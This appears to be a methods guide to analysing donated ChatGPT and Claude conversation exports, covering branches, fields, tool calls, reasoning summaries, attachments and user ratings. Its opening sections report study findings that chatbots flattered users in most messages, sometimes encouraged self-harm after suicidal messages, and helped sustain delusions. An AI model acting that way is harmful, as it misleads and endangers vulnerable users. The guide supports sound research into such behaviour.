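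The chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. The researchers checked by hand every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent.

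### What the one-branch rule could change in the results

For logs in ChatGPT's JSON format, Moore and colleagues traced each conversation back to the root from `current_node`, or from the deepest leaf if `current_node` was missing, and omitted hidden nodes. Ten of the 19 logs were in this format. The study's per-participant counts add up to 354,065 messages for these ten, about 90% of the total. The other logs were PDF, Word and HTML files. A PDF or Word copy of a chat probably shows only one branch.

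Leaving out replies that are not on the active path probably has little effect on the overall rate of a common behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of the replies on the active path, and a share *f* of all replies lies outside it, the rate among all replies is between *p*(1 − *f*) and *p*(1 − *f*) + *f*. With *p* at 70% and *f* at 5%, the range is 66.5% to 71.5%. The study does not report *f*, but its finding that sycophancy was common could be wrong for this reason only if users had discarded a large share of the chatbots' replies.

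Leaving out discarded branches can change counts of rare behaviours. Gemini labelled 106 of roughly 209,500 chatbot messages as facilitating self-harm. If another 5% of replies lay on discarded branches, about 11,000 would be uncoded, and 106 harmful ones among them would double the count. The count was already shaky, because raters confirmed the label on only three of the ten messages they checked. Leaving out these branches can also change the results for the chatbot's responses to the 69 suicidal messages. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm within the next three messages in about seven of these cases (9.9%). A case counts as safe if the user received a harmful reply, regenerated it and continued from a safe one.

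The rule could exaggerate the link between romance and long conversations. Suppose ChatGPT makes a romantic remark and the user, who dislikes it, asks for another reply. The rule drops the remark and its short continuation, but keeps romantic remarks that users welcomed and everything that followed them. The rule could also understate the link. A user may have exchanged hundreds of romantic messages on one branch, then edited an early message and written only a little more. The rule would then drop the long branch because `current_node` is on the short one.

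Omitting hidden nodes affects the explanation of a reply more than its label, because most codes concern the visible words. One exception is the code for reflective summaries, in which the chatbot restates what the user has said. This code excludes summaries the user explicitly requested. Gemini did not receive the hidden messages, which can contain a standing request for summaries, so it may have counted some requested summaries as sycophancy.

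*The Dynamics of Delusion*, a companion study, depends even more on the order of messages. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same coding method on 390,447 messages from 19 people to find out whether users or chatbots sustain delusions. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later ones are delusional, and this influence fades from turn to turn. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but had a half-life of only 0.46 chatbot turns. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker but had a somewhat longer half-life of 0.81 user turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest on average over the conversations, with a half-life of 2.52 turns. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the model made it fit the data much worse. Mehta and colleagues take this as evidence of a feedback loop, but note that such patterns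 over time cannot prove causation.

The companion study probably used the same single-branch logs, in which case regeneration could produce part of this pattern. For example, a user who believes that ChatGPT is conscious might request a new reply whenever it denies this. On the active path, ChatGPT would appear to keep up the claim by itself, and in the statistical model this persistence would appear to come from its earlier messages rather than from the user's choices. Neither paper reports how often participants regenerated replies, so the size of this effect is unknown.

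Repeating both analyses on conversations without branches would be a useful test, since the one-branch rule discards no replies there. If the results were similar, discarded branches would be unlikely to explain the findings. Different results would be hard to interpret, because such conversations may also be shorter or calmer than the rest. For now only the researchers can run this test, because they are not releasing the full logs.

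## Reading a Claude conversation file

Claude's app also lets users edit a message or retry a reply, but its export stores a conversation as a list of messages instead of a tree. A list is easier to read. However, published descriptions of the export disagree on whether it includes edits and retries, and none mentions a field that names the model.

### The fields of a conversation

The invented fragment below uses fields that Portable AI Memory listed in February 2026.

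```json
{
  "uuid": "c1",
  "name": "Lisbon trip",
  "summary": "",
  "created_at": "2026-03-03T09:30:00.000Z",
  "updated_at": "2026-03-03T09:30:06.000Z",
  "account": {"uuid": "acc7"},
  "chat_messages": [
    {
      "uuid": "m1",
      "sender": "human",
      "text": "Is Lisbon warm in May?",
      "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Is Lisbon warm in May?"}],
      "created_at": "2026-03-03T09:30:00.000Z",
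      "updated_at": "2026-03-03T09:30:00.000Z",
      "attachments": [], "files": []
    },
    {
      "uuid": "m2",
      "sender": "assistant",
      "text": "Yes, it is usually mild and sunny.",
      "content": [
        {"type": "text", "text": "Yes, it is usually mild and sunny.",
         "citations": [],
         "start_timestamp": "2026-03-03T09:30:04.000Z",
         "stop_timestamp": "2026-03-03T09:30:06.000Z"}
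      ],
      "created_at": "2026-03-03T09:30:06.000Z",
      "updated_at": "2026-03-03T09:30:06.000Z",
      "attachments": [], "files": []
    }
  ]
}
```

The first `uuid` identifies the conversation, and `name` is its title. `account.uuid` identifies the user, so it is the same in all of a donor's conversations. The times are text in ISO 8601 format, and the final `Z` stands for UTC. According to a comment in pond's code, conversations in the file are sorted by `updated_at`, so they may not appear in the order they began.

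Each message in `chat_messages` has its own identifier and timestamps, and its `sender` is either `human` or `assistant`. A `human` entry is not necessarily something the user typed. pond's code treats a `human` entry containing only tool results as a tool message, and a count of user messages should exclude such entries.

Each part of a message can have a `start_timestamp` and a `stop_timestamp`. The names suggest that these mark when Claude began and finished the part. If so, the difference between them is how long Claude took to write it. In the fragment, the timestamps for the visible answer are two seconds apart.

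`attachments` and `files` both describe material that came with a message. Portable AI Memory merges them into one list, and no description explains the difference. Anthropic's pages conflict on whether the archive includes uploads. According to the help page, the archive excludes the original files, but *Import history from claude.ai* recommends the downloaded archive to people who want to bring their uploads along. According to pond's code, the export has no file contents.

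The file format also varies. Portable AI Memory and pond describe `conversations.json` as one array, but the undated *Chat Import Schema* expects `conversations.jsonl`, with one conversation per line. A program can tell them apart by the first character, since an array starts with a square bracket.

### When `text` and `content` differ

A message can store its words twice, as a single string in `text` and as a list of typed parts in `content`. Portable AI Memory found five types of part: `text`, `thinking`, `tool_use`, `tool_result` and `token_budget`, the last of which holds no useful data. For a simple question, the string and the parts should match. No description explains what the string contains when Claude reasons, searches the web and then answers.

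The parts are therefore the better source. They keep the answer separate from the reasoning and show where in the reply Claude used a tool. LLM Conversations Viewer's *Conversation Parsing Specification* takes a message's words only from parts of the type `text` and joins them with line breaks.

Some files may have no parts. LLM Conversations Viewer's *Supported Formats* gives a sample record, with timestamps from January 2024, whose messages have `text` but no `content`. pond reads only the parts, so it would import these messages without their words. But a script that reads only `text` would miss a tool call in a message whose `text` is empty.

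A program should use the parts if there are any, otherwise use `text`, and record which it used. It should also compare the two. A mismatch in a reply with tool calls may be harmless, but a mismatch in a message with a single text part suggests that the format has changed or that somebody has edited the file.

### Does the file keep edits and retries?

Most descriptions present the messages as a simple sequence, but MemoryPlugin's *Convert your Claude export to markdown* says that the export contains the full message tree and that its converter follows the active branch.

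| Source | Date | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable AI Memory | February 2026 | Conversations are linear; no parent field listed | Check against a real export of 90 conversations |
| pond | Undated; test data from January 2026 | None stated; the code reads messages in list order and no parent field | Code whose comments cite an export of 1,488 conversations |
| LLM Conversations Viewer | Undated; sample times from January 2024 | Simple chronological list | Short sample record |
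| *Chat Import Schema* | Undated | Flat list | Description of an import program |
| MemoryPlugin | Undated | Full tree, including edits and retries | Statement by a vendor, without field names or a sample |

Portable AI Memory has the strongest evidence because it names the export it checked, though it calls its description "best-effort". pond's code is weaker evidence, since a program can ignore a field that exists. MemoryPlugin has reason to know the structure because it offers a converter, but the page offering it also says the export doesn't cover what Claude remembers. The archive contains a memory file, so the page is wrong or out of date on at least that point.

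Claude's servers keep the branches created by edits and retries. *Claude Branch Viewer*, a browser extension updated in July 2026, displays them as a tree. twilligon's *claude-backup*, which worked as of 31 October 2025, downloads all branches through the website's internal interface. Anthropic could therefore include them in the export, but these tools don't show whether it does, because neither reads the export.

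The best dated evidence suggests that Claude exports had no parent links as of February 2026, but it is unclear whether later exports do. Without parent links, the message list could still contain either the visible path alone or every version of every message in chronological order. Researchers have to check their own archives to find out.

### Rebuilding the active path

If the messages do have parent links, these steps recover the active path:

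1. Collect the `uuid` of every message in the conversation.
2. Look for a message field that holds the `uuid` of an earlier message in the same conversation. This works whatever Anthropic calls the field.
3. Look for a field on the conversation itself that holds a message's `uuid`. It probably marks the last selected message. If there is none, take the newest message that is nobody's parent, and label the path as a guess.
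4. Follow the parent links from that message to the start and reverse the result. The first message may point to a placeholder that is not in the list.
5. Keep the remaining messages, each with its parent and a label that it is off the path.

The guess in step 3 fails if the user went back to an older version before the export. Claude's app has arrows for switching between versions, and no description of the export lists a field that records which version the user selected.

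Without parent links, a researcher cannot choose between the active path and all replies. In the earlier Lisbon example, neither of the two replies on the active path flattered the user, but two of the four replies overall did. If the same conversation had taken place in Claude, a list of the visible path would give only the count of zero in two, and a list of every version would give only the count of two in four. Comparing the second count with ChatGPT's active path would make Claude look more flattering than it was.

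A list of every version also makes edits hard to notice. A retry would appear as two `assistant` entries in a row, which a program can find. An edit would appear as a question, a reply, a similar question and another reply, so a rater might think the user had repeated themselves. If the list has only the visible path, a retry leaves at most a long pause between the question and the remaining reply, and a slow reply would leave the same pause.

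### No documented field names the model

No published description of a Claude export lists a field for the model, either per message or per conversation. Portable AI Memory and pond list none, *Chat Import Schema* labels its model field "ChatGPT only", and LLM Conversations Viewer records a model for ChatGPT and for Z.ai, another chatbot, but not for Claude.

Claude's website stores a model name for each conversation, but that name can change. The developer agoramachina explains in *История версий «Claude Exporter»*, the release notes of a browser extension, that claude.ai moves a chat to a new model when the old one is retired. Since May 2026 the extension has saved the name each time it loads the list of chats, so it can still show the earlier model. If Anthropic added the website's model name to the export, the file would show the conversation's current model, which may not have written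 the older replies. A single name per conversation would also not show whether the model changed partway through.

Some existing fields look like substitutes:

- `name` is the title of a conversation, or in a tool part the name of the tool, such as `web_search`.
- `sender` is `assistant` for every reply, whichever model wrote it.
- `flags`, a field on the parts, was null wherever Portable AI Memory looked.
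- A `thinking` part shows that the model produced visible reasoning, which several models can do.

Import programs add their own labels. Portable AI Memory's format gives every Claude conversation the provider name `claude`, and pond adds `claude-ai-export` as the "source agent". These labels identify the product and the type of file but not the model, which researchers can estimate separately from dates and other clues.

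### Linking a conversation to its project

`projects.json` stores projects separately from the chats. Each project has a `uuid`, a `creator` and instruction text in `prompt_template`. Portable AI Memory lists no field in the chat or project records that links a chat to its project. `memories.json` uses project identifiers, but only to attach a memory text to each project.

pond's output can mislead here. It gives every conversation a `project` value, but this is a copy of `account.uuid`, so all of a donor's chats appear to belong to one project. Anthropic's import instructions don't settle the question either. They explain that imported chats appear in the sidebar and imported projects as "Spaces", but not whether the chats return to their projects.

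The missing link between chats and projects makes it harder to tell what caused a reply. Suppose a donor has a project with the instruction "Encourage me and never criticise my drafts", and Claude praises a weak draft in one of their chats. The instruction may explain the praise if the chat was in that project; otherwise, the model is a more likely cause.

A program can search each conversation for the identifiers in `projects.json` without knowing the name of the field that holds them. If it finds none, the donor can open each project in the app and list its chats. A donor whose archive contains no projects may still have had some in the past. For Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic's *Export your organization's data* confirms that the export omits projects deleted before it was made.

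### A four-action test

Researchers can check most of these points on their own account in a few minutes:

1. Create a project without instructions and start a chat in it. Send "Give me a random five-digit number. Code K1" and write down the reply.
2. Edit the message so that the code is K2, and write down the new reply.
3. Retry that reply and write down the third number.
4. Switch to another model, ask for a new number with the code K3, and write down the fourth reply. Do not type a model's name in the chat, because a search of the file would find it there.
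5. Do the same in a second chat in the project. At the end, use the arrows to return to K1, then reload the page to check that the app still shows K1.
6. Export the full history and search both conversations for the codes, the numbers and the names of the two models.

| Action | Trace to look for |
|---|---|
| Sending a message | A `human` entry with K1 or K2 |
| Editing it | Entries with both K1 and K2 |
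| Retrying the reply | Both the second and the third number |
| Changing the model | A model name, or an unfamiliar field whose value changes between the third and fourth replies |

Each chat produces three user messages and four replies. If the export has all seven messages for both chats, it keeps every version, and the next step is to look for a parent link. If it has four messages for the first chat and two for the second, it keeps only the path the user last selected. If it has four for both, it keeps only the newest path, whatever the user selected. If the app returned to K2 after the reload, Claude had not saved the choice, and the second chat can't be used to tell the last two cases apart.

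If the model name appears only once for the whole conversation, researchers cannot tell which model wrote each reply. They can also search the two conversations for the project's `uuid`, which would link them to the project if it appears in both. The results apply only to that type of account on that date, so a study should repeat the test for each new batch of exports.

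## Finding tool use, web sources, reasoning and attachments

When ChatGPT or Claude searches the web or runs code, the user sees one answer, but the export can hold separate entries for the model's call to the tool, the tool's result and the final text. These entries are the best evidence of where a statement in the answer came from. However, many programs for reading exports filter them out, and sometimes only a web page's title and link remain.

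### From the call to the answer

In ChatGPT's format, each step is a separate message in the tree. The `recipient` field is `all` for ordinary messages and the name of the tool for tool calls. The table shows an invented search and an invented code run, with the content types that *Data Models* listed in early 2026.

| Step | Role | Recipient | Content type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: call | `assistant` | `web.run` | `code` | The query "Lisbon weather mid June" |
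| Search: result | `tool` | `all` | `sonic_webpage` | A page's address, title, snippet and text |
| Search: answer | `assistant` | `all` | `text` | "Expect about 25 °C." |
| Code: call | `assistant` | The code tool | `code` | `print(25 * 9 / 5 + 32)` |
| Code: result | `tool` | `all` | `execution_output` | `77.0` |
| Code: answer | `assistant` | `all` | `text` | "That is 77 °F." |

The role in the two call rows is uncertain. In OpenAI's developer documentation for its harmony message format, the assistant addresses a call to a named tool, which then replies under its own name, but *Data Models* lists `code` under the `tool` role. Tool names also vary between sources. Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT Search* calls the search tool `web.run`, while *Data Models* calls it `web.search`. Treating any message with a recipient other than `all` as a call is therefore safer. This rule also finds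 messages to `bio`, the tool that saves memories.

Claude's format has no recipients. A call and its result are parts of a message, and each part carries the tool's name. This invented search follows the structure that Portable AI Memory found in February 2026:

```json
"content": [
  {"type": "tool_use", "id": null, "name": "web_search",
   "input": {"query": "Lisbon weather mid June"},
   "message": "Searching the web"},
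  {"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": null, "name": "web_search",
   "content": [{"type": "knowledge",
                "title": "Lisbon climate", "url": "..."}],
   "is_error": false},
  {"type": "text", "text": "Expect about 25 °C.", "citations": []}
]
```

A code run should look similar, with the program in `input` and its output in the result's `content`, but none of the descriptions includes an example of one.

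The two null identifiers make it hard to match results to calls. pond leaves the link empty because matching by tool name could pick the wrong search when there are two. The order of the parts usually helps. In the donated chats that Amani and colleagues studied, Claude sent one query at a time, so a result probably belongs to the call just before it, whereas ChatGPT often sent several queries at once.

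### What the export keeps of each kind of material

The table draws on *Data Models* and *ChatGPT Export Format* (early 2026), Portable AI Memory (February 2026), Epoch AI's upload page (June 2026), Anthropic's help pages (November 2026) and a record of a generated image from 2024.

| Material | Kept | Shortened, lost or undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | In the call | Missing for many ChatGPT searches |
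| Retrieved pages | ChatGPT: address, title, snippet, sometimes the text. Claude: title and address | Claude: no page text in the documented example |
| Citations | Links to the cited pages. Claude: a `citations` list on the text part | The passage behind each citation is undocumented |
| Code and output | ChatGPT: the program, printed output and some files | Claude: no documented example |
| Generated images | The image. In 2024, also the prompt, a seed and a generation identifier | Newer records are undocumented |
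| Deep-research reports | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Canvas documents (ChatGPT) | Files in a workspace folder | Earlier versions are undocumented |
| Artifacts (Claude) | Undocumented, possibly in the `input` of a tool call | Undocumented |
| Voice | ChatGPT: audio files. Claude: recordings shared with Anthropic | The storage of transcripts is undocumented |
| Agent actions | ChatGPT: screenshots and browser state | No documented type for clicks or typing |
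| Connected apps | No documented content type | Undocumented |

**Searches.** ChatGPT exports often omit search queries. Amani and colleagues report query statistics only for turns with available queries. They counted 48,226 ChatGPT queries, an average of 3.07 per prompt, which implies about 15,700 turns, or 37% of the 42,273 turns with a search. For Claude, the same calculation gives about 1,630 of 1,696 turns. Result addresses are missing far less often from ChatGPT exports. The team counted 1,196,238 of them, an average of 28.4 per response, which implies about 42,100 responses, nearly all of those with a search. A program that detects searches by their queries would therefore miss most ChatGPT searches.

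The format of the queries can also change without notice. In August 2026, on at least one account, ChatGPT's search call changed from JSON to compact text with one search per line, and a metadata field that had repeated the queries disappeared.

According to OpenAI's help page on web search, ChatGPT may search automatically, and users can also start a search themselves. No documented field records which one happened, so a rise in search calls could come from users, the model or both.

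**Pages.** *Data Models* describes the `text` field of a search result as the full page, but Amani and colleagues downloaded the pages again to check claims against them. This suggests that many donated files lacked the text or had too little of it. ChatGPT may not have read the full page either. Resoneo (2026) reverse-engineered ChatGPT's search and found that it opened no pages for any of 493 free-tier answers. In the paid thinking mode, it opened pages in one conversation in six. Most of these answers must have drawn on what the search engine returned, so a snippet in the export can be better evidence of what ChatGPT read than the full page is.

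**Images.** The image record in *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json* has a `prompt` field with the text the image generator received. The user's request is in an earlier message and may be worded differently, so comparing the two can show what ChatGPT added. The seed belongs to the image generator and does not help reproduce ChatGPT's text. The forum user found neither the prompt nor the seed inside a downloaded image. In February 2026, Portable AI Memory described exported images as PNG files that end in `.dat` and carry metadata in C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from.

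**Deep research.** ChatGPT's deep-research mode writes long reports from many web sources. The way two unofficial tools handle these reports suggests that the app may store them separately from ordinary messages. Crimsab promises only "best-effort" capture in *ChatGPT Conversation Export*, with manual pasting as a fallback, and the script also runs on a separate web address for deep research. *export-chatgpt* gives the reports their own heading. Neither tool reads the official export, so researchers should compare one report in a donor's app with the file before measuring the length or sourcing of these reports.

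The script in *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats*, written for an archive from September 2026, looks for text inside objects as well as in plain strings. Voice transcripts may be stored in such objects, and a program that reads only strings would then miss them. A transcript also omits tone of voice, which may have influenced the reply if the model received the audio.

An agent's screenshots have the type `computer_output`. They show what was on the screen but not necessarily what the agent clicked. The provider may also store some agent sessions outside the export. The best way to find data from connected apps, such as a mailbox, is to list every tool name and unknown content type in the archive and read a few examples of each.

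### Reasoning summaries and thinking parts

ChatGPT's `reasoning_recap` messages contain a short line such as "Thought for 12s". Its `thoughts` messages contain a list of entries, each with a `summary`, `content` text and a `finished` flag. *Data Models* calls these entries an internal reasoning chain, but *chatgpt_to_markdown.models*, the code reference for the same converter, calls them summary blocks. The second description fits OpenAI's practice of hiding its models' raw reasoning from ChatGPT users. Claude's `thinking` parts contain text, a list of `summaries` and a `cut_off` field, whose name suggests that the text can be incomplete.

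No description claims that either export contains the model's full reasoning, and Amani and colleagues list hidden reasoning among the things their donated files do not show. Even a complete reasoning text would include only the words the model wrote before its answer, not the computation that produced them.

Reasoning material still supports some conclusions. A recap shows that ChatGPT used a reasoning mode and roughly how long it reasoned. If a thought quotes a sentence from an attached file, that sentence very probably reached the model. An idea that appears in a thought before a search cannot have come from that search.

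The absence of an idea is much weaker evidence, because the summary may have left it out. A missing mention of a safety concern does not show that the model overlooked it. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If the recorded thoughts become shorter from one year to the next, the model may be reasoning less, or the provider may have changed how it summarises.

### Matching attachments to files

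A ChatGPT message can refer to a file in two places. An `asset_pointer` in the content holds a reference such as `file-service://file-8Vk2`, and `metadata.attachments` lists each attachment's `id`, `name` and `size`. *ChatGPT Export Format* describes a second kind of pointer, `sediment://`, as a legacy form. The September 2026 script handles that form and not `file-service://`, so a program should accept both. To match pointers to files:

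1. Collect the identifiers from both places and remove the part up to `://`.
2. List the files in every folder of the archive and extract the identifier from each name. `file-8Vk2-notes.pdf` gives `file-8Vk2`, while `file_00ab-notes.pdf` and `file_00ab.dat` both give `file_00ab`.
3. Match the identifiers exactly, and check that the file's size agrees with the size in the message.
4. Determine the file's type from its first bytes, since `.dat` could be an image or a recording.
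5. If nothing matches, search by size and, for images, by width and height. Label such a match as a guess.

If no file matches but the manifest lists the file, it probably went missing during download or repacking. If the manifest doesn't list it, OpenAI probably never included it. The file may have expired or the user may have deleted it, and none of the descriptions mentions a field that would distinguish expiry from deletion.

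The model may have read only part of a file. *Data Models* describes `tether_quote` as text that a tool called `myfiles_browser` extracted from a file. This text can show what reached the model even if the original file is missing. It is also better evidence than the original, because a claim on page 40 is irrelevant if the tool returned only page 2. However, *chatgpt_to_markdown.models* describes `tether_quote` as a quote from a web page, so researchers should check which tool sent the message before assuming the text came from a file.

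Claude's export is less useful here because it probably lacks the original files. Neither Portable AI Memory nor pond lists the fields inside an `attachments` entry, so you would need to look at your own entries to see whether they include extracted text. If they don't, only the donor, who may have edited the file since, can supply it.

### Where did a false claim come from?

Suppose a user attaches `itinerary.pdf` and asks ChatGPT whether they can visit Casa Verde, an invented museum, on Sunday. ChatGPT searches the web and wrongly replies that the museum is closed on Sundays. The stored messages may show whether the error came from a web page, the file or the model.

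The first step is to read the user's message and the earlier turns, since the user may have introduced the error. The next steps are to read the file's extracted text and then the search query. The query "Casa Verde opening hours" is neutral, but "Casa Verde closed Sundays" would mean that the claim came before the search results. The last step is to read every search result, including those the answer does not cite.

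Uncited search results matter because they can be the only support for a claim in an answer. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and used a language model to check each against the pages. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page. These figures are approximate. The model agreed with the majority of human raters in 93% of a sample of only 30 cases, but the raters agreed with each other in just 78%, little better than chance on Fleiss' kappa (0.167).

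| What the stored messages contain | Verdict on "closed on Sundays" |
|---|---|
| A search result has the claim; the file and earlier messages do not | Probably from the page |
| The extracted file text has the claim; the results do not | Probably from the file |
| Both have it | From the page, the file or both |
| The query has it, but no earlier message or file does | From the model or from input the export omits |
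| The results are complete and none has it, nor does the file | From the model or from input the export omits |
| The results give Sunday opening hours | The model misread or ignored them, unless another source has the claim |
| The result is missing, or has only a title and an address | Undetermined |

Researchers can never be certain from an export file that a response came from the model alone, because the model may also have received instructions or memories that the file does not show. It may also have drawn on earlier chats. Willison, a software developer, observed in 2025 that Claude looked up past chats through visible tool calls, while ChatGPT automatically added details from them to a new conversation. An export may therefore show when Claude used an earlier chat but not when ChatGPT did.

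A missing tool result is not enough reason to attribute a claim to the model. Before marking the claim's source "undetermined", a researcher can check `tool_messages.json`, which held tool responses in ChatGPT exports in February 2026, and look for a `system_error` message. If the search failed, the claim did not come from its results. In a Claude file, `is_error` serves the same purpose.

If the address survives, the researcher can open the page or, better, an archived copy from around the date of the answer, since a page that now has the correct hours may have had the wrong ones in 2025. In the study by Amani and colleagues, 86% of the 159,580 search results that ChatGPT cited were reachable, nearly 4% no longer existed or may never have existed, and the result was unclear for 10%. If the page contains the false claim, it is a likely source, though ChatGPT may have seen only a snippet without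 the claim.

Average accuracy scores can't be used to determine whether a particular claim came from a web page. ChatGPT's claims that no page supported averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. A false claim is therefore somewhat more likely to lack a source, but many false claims come from pages.

A study of many false claims should separately report those whose source can't be determined. Suppose that of 100 false claims, 40 came from web pages, 10 came from files, 20 had complete records showing no outside source, and 30 had missing results. The share without an outside source is then between 20% and 50%. Dropping the 30 undetermined claims would give 29%, which is correct only if they resemble the others.

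### Counting answers instead of messages

Counting tool messages as replies can distort measured rates. Suppose ChatGPT gives 100 answers, of which 30 flatter the user, and makes one tool call for each of 40 answers. The file then has 180 messages that the user did not write: 100 answers, 40 calls and 40 results. Counting all of them as replies reduces the measured flattery rate from 30% to 17%. Counting only those with the role `assistant` gives 21%, if calls have that role. If ChatGPT uses a tool for 80 of the next 100 answers and flatters just as often, counting all the messages gives 12%, and the researcher would report a decline in flattery when only tool use had changed.

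In ChatGPT's format, a final answer is a message with the role `assistant`, the recipient `all` and visible content. Messages in the `commentary` channel need a separate category because they can contain remarks the model makes between steps. In Claude's format, the text parts before and after a tool call belong to the same reply.

Mixing up the roles also attributes a retrieved page's words, such as an insult or medical advice, to ChatGPT. But removing all tool messages can discard generated content. The September 2026 script keeps only `user` and `assistant` messages, so it would drop a generated image stored with the role `tool`, as the one from 2024 was.

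Programs also differ in what they include in a reply. That script skips thoughts, but the transcripts made by *Stream, analyze, and export ChatGPT conversations to Markdown, text, or JSON* include them by default, so measured reply lengths could differ for the same archive. One ChatGPT answer can involve several search queries, so counting search calls is different from counting answers that used search.

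Published totals need the same care. Karnam and colleagues report 825,000 interactions from 300 ChatGPT users. Amani and colleagues extended that collection to 310 users but report only 690,754 turns. Neither paper explains the difference. A different unit of counting or stricter filtering could explain it, so dividing a figure from one paper by a total from the other would be unreliable.

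## Using regenerations, edits and ratings as signs of dissatisfaction

Besides writing another message, users can react to a reply in four ways that may leave a trace. They can regenerate the reply, edit the message that led to it, rate it with a thumb, or choose between two replies shown side by side. These reactions are a poor measure of quality, because people regenerate good replies and leave bad ones alone. Researchers may still want to use them when they can't judge thousands of replies by hand.

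| Reaction | Trace in a ChatGPT export | Trace in a Claude export |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | Two or more replies to one user message | Undocumented; possibly two `assistant` entries in a row |
| Edit | Two or more user messages at the same point | Undocumented; possibly two similar questions |
| Thumbs rating or comment | `message_feedback.json` | No documented file or field |
| Choice between two replies | `model_comparisons.json` in 2023; undocumented since | No documented file or field |

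### Finding regenerations and edits in the tree

Counting a user message's children is not enough to find regenerations, because the first node after the message may be a search call or a hidden instruction. A rule that also works with tools starts from the final answers:

1. From each visible user message, follow every branch to the next visible user message or to the end of the branch.
2. Note the last final answer on each of these stretches, and count each answer only once.
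3. If there are *n* answers, count *n* − 1 regenerations. The answer with the earliest `create_time` is the original.

Researchers can count edits by grouping the visible user messages that directly follow the same visible message, or that start the conversation. A group of *n* messages contains *n* − 1 edits.

*Data Models* and *ChatGPT Export Format* mention only edits as a cause of branches. A researcher should therefore regenerate a reply in a test chat and check that the export contains both versions before trusting a count of zero regenerations.

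Both rules find actions, and many of these actions have nothing to do with dissatisfaction:

| Other explanation | Clue in the file | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The connection failed | The first reply is empty or stops mid-sentence, or the user sent the same text twice | Exclude |
| The user wanted to try another model | The replies have different model slugs | Count separately, since a router can also change the slug |
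| The user was curious or wanted variety | Many replies to one request for names, poems or pictures | Report such requests separately |
| ChatGPT showed two replies side by side | The replies have almost the same `create_time` | Exclude |
| A tool created an extra branch | The branch has no final answer | The rule already ignores it |
| The user fixed a typo | The two messages differ by a few characters | Exclude after reading |
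| The user replaced the question with a new one | The two messages share few words | Exclude after reading |

A person needs to check the last two clues because even a small edit can change what the user is asking. Changing "Lisbon" to "London" replaces only three letters but makes it a different question, while adding "briefly" is probably a complaint about length. A researcher can read a random sample of 200 detected actions to estimate how many were complaints. If 80 were, the raw count is about 2.5 times the actual number of complaints.

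The rules also miss users who complain in a new message, such as "No, shorter", or who give up and start a new chat, because neither action creates a branch.

### Regenerations per reply and per user

The denominator of a regeneration rate should include every final answer that the user could have regenerated, including answers produced by an earlier regeneration, but not tool messages. If a certain kind of reply, such as a voice reply, has no regenerations in any archive, the app may not have offered the option for it, so those replies should be left out.

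Here are five invented donors:

| Donor | Answered questions | Regenerations | Eligible replies | Regenerations per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 190 | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Ben | 98 | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Chloe | 97 | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Dev | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Eve | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 | 25% |
| All, pooled | 1,985 | 515 | 2,500 | 20.6% |

The pooled regeneration rate of 20.6% describes the full set of replies but doesn't match any of the five users' own rates. Eve contributed 80% of the replies and 97% of the regenerations, and without her the rate is 3%. The five users' own rates average 7%, and their median of 3% better describes a typical user.

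Even Eve may be less dissatisfied than her regeneration rate suggests. If all 500 of her regenerations came from 60 questions, mostly requests for story openings, then she regenerated replies to only 4% of her questions. This share is worth reporting alongside the rate per reply.

A heavy user can also create a false trend. If Eve had started using ChatGPT in June, the pooled rate would have jumped from about 3% to more than 20% without any change in the model. Comparing each user's rate before and after a date avoids this error. To estimate the uncertainty, a researcher should resample whole users, because Eve's 2,000 replies are not independent observations.

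### Matching a rating to its reply

In spring 2023, a rating record named the message it belonged to. An article republished by TOPBOTS, a website about AI, shows a record with a `message_id`, a `conversation_id`, the rating `thumbsDown` and a `content` field with the tag `not-helpful`. The sample in *ChatGPT Export Format*, from January 2026, has a `conversation_id`, the rating `thumbs_up`, a time, and an `id` that looks like the rating's own identifier. However, *chatgpt_to_markdown.models*, which belongs to the same project, describes the ratings as "keyed by message ID". Researchers can find out which description fits their files by trying these matches in order:

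1. If the record has a `message_id`, look for it among the identifiers of both nodes and messages. In the 2023 sample, the system message and its node have different identifiers.
2. If it has none, look for the record's `id` in the same way.
3. If neither matches, open the conversation and list every final answer with a `create_time` before the rating's. These are the candidates.

A search for rated replies has to cover the whole conversation tree, because a user may rate a reply down and then regenerate it, which takes the rated reply off the active path. Rating times are stored as text in UTC, so a program has to convert them before comparing them with `create_time`.

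Suppose a donor gave a thumbs-down at 20:41 in a conversation with replies from 20:30, 20:34, 20:40 and 20:55. The rating must apply to one of the first three replies, because the last did not exist yet. The 20:40 reply is the most likely, but the donor may have scrolled up to rate an older one. If raters judge all three flattering, or none of them, it doesn't matter to a study of flattery which one the donor rated. If they judge only some of them flattering, it is best to treat the rating as applying to the whole conversation, or to run the analysis once for each of the three replies to see whether the result changes.

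Portable AI Memory described the file in February 2026 as containing ratings "with text descriptions", but the rating record in *Data Models* has no field for these comments, so a program built on that model may drop them. The model would also reject a record with the 2023 spelling, because it accepts only `thumbs_up` and `thumbs_down`. In the 2023 format, the tags are JSON stored inside a string, so a program has to parse that string after parsing the file.

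Claude's app also has thumbs buttons, but no published description of its export lists a file or field for ratings, and Anthropic's list of the archive's contents doesn't mention them. Researchers can test this by rating a reply, adding a comment with an unusual code word, and searching the next export for that word. Until someone finds ratings in a Claude archive, researchers can't compare the two products by their ratings.

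### Records of a choice between two replies

The archive TOPBOTS describes had five files, including `model_comparisons.json`. The sample record dates from 7 April 2023, and OpenAI introduced the export button around 25 April, so OpenAI was storing comparisons before users could download them.

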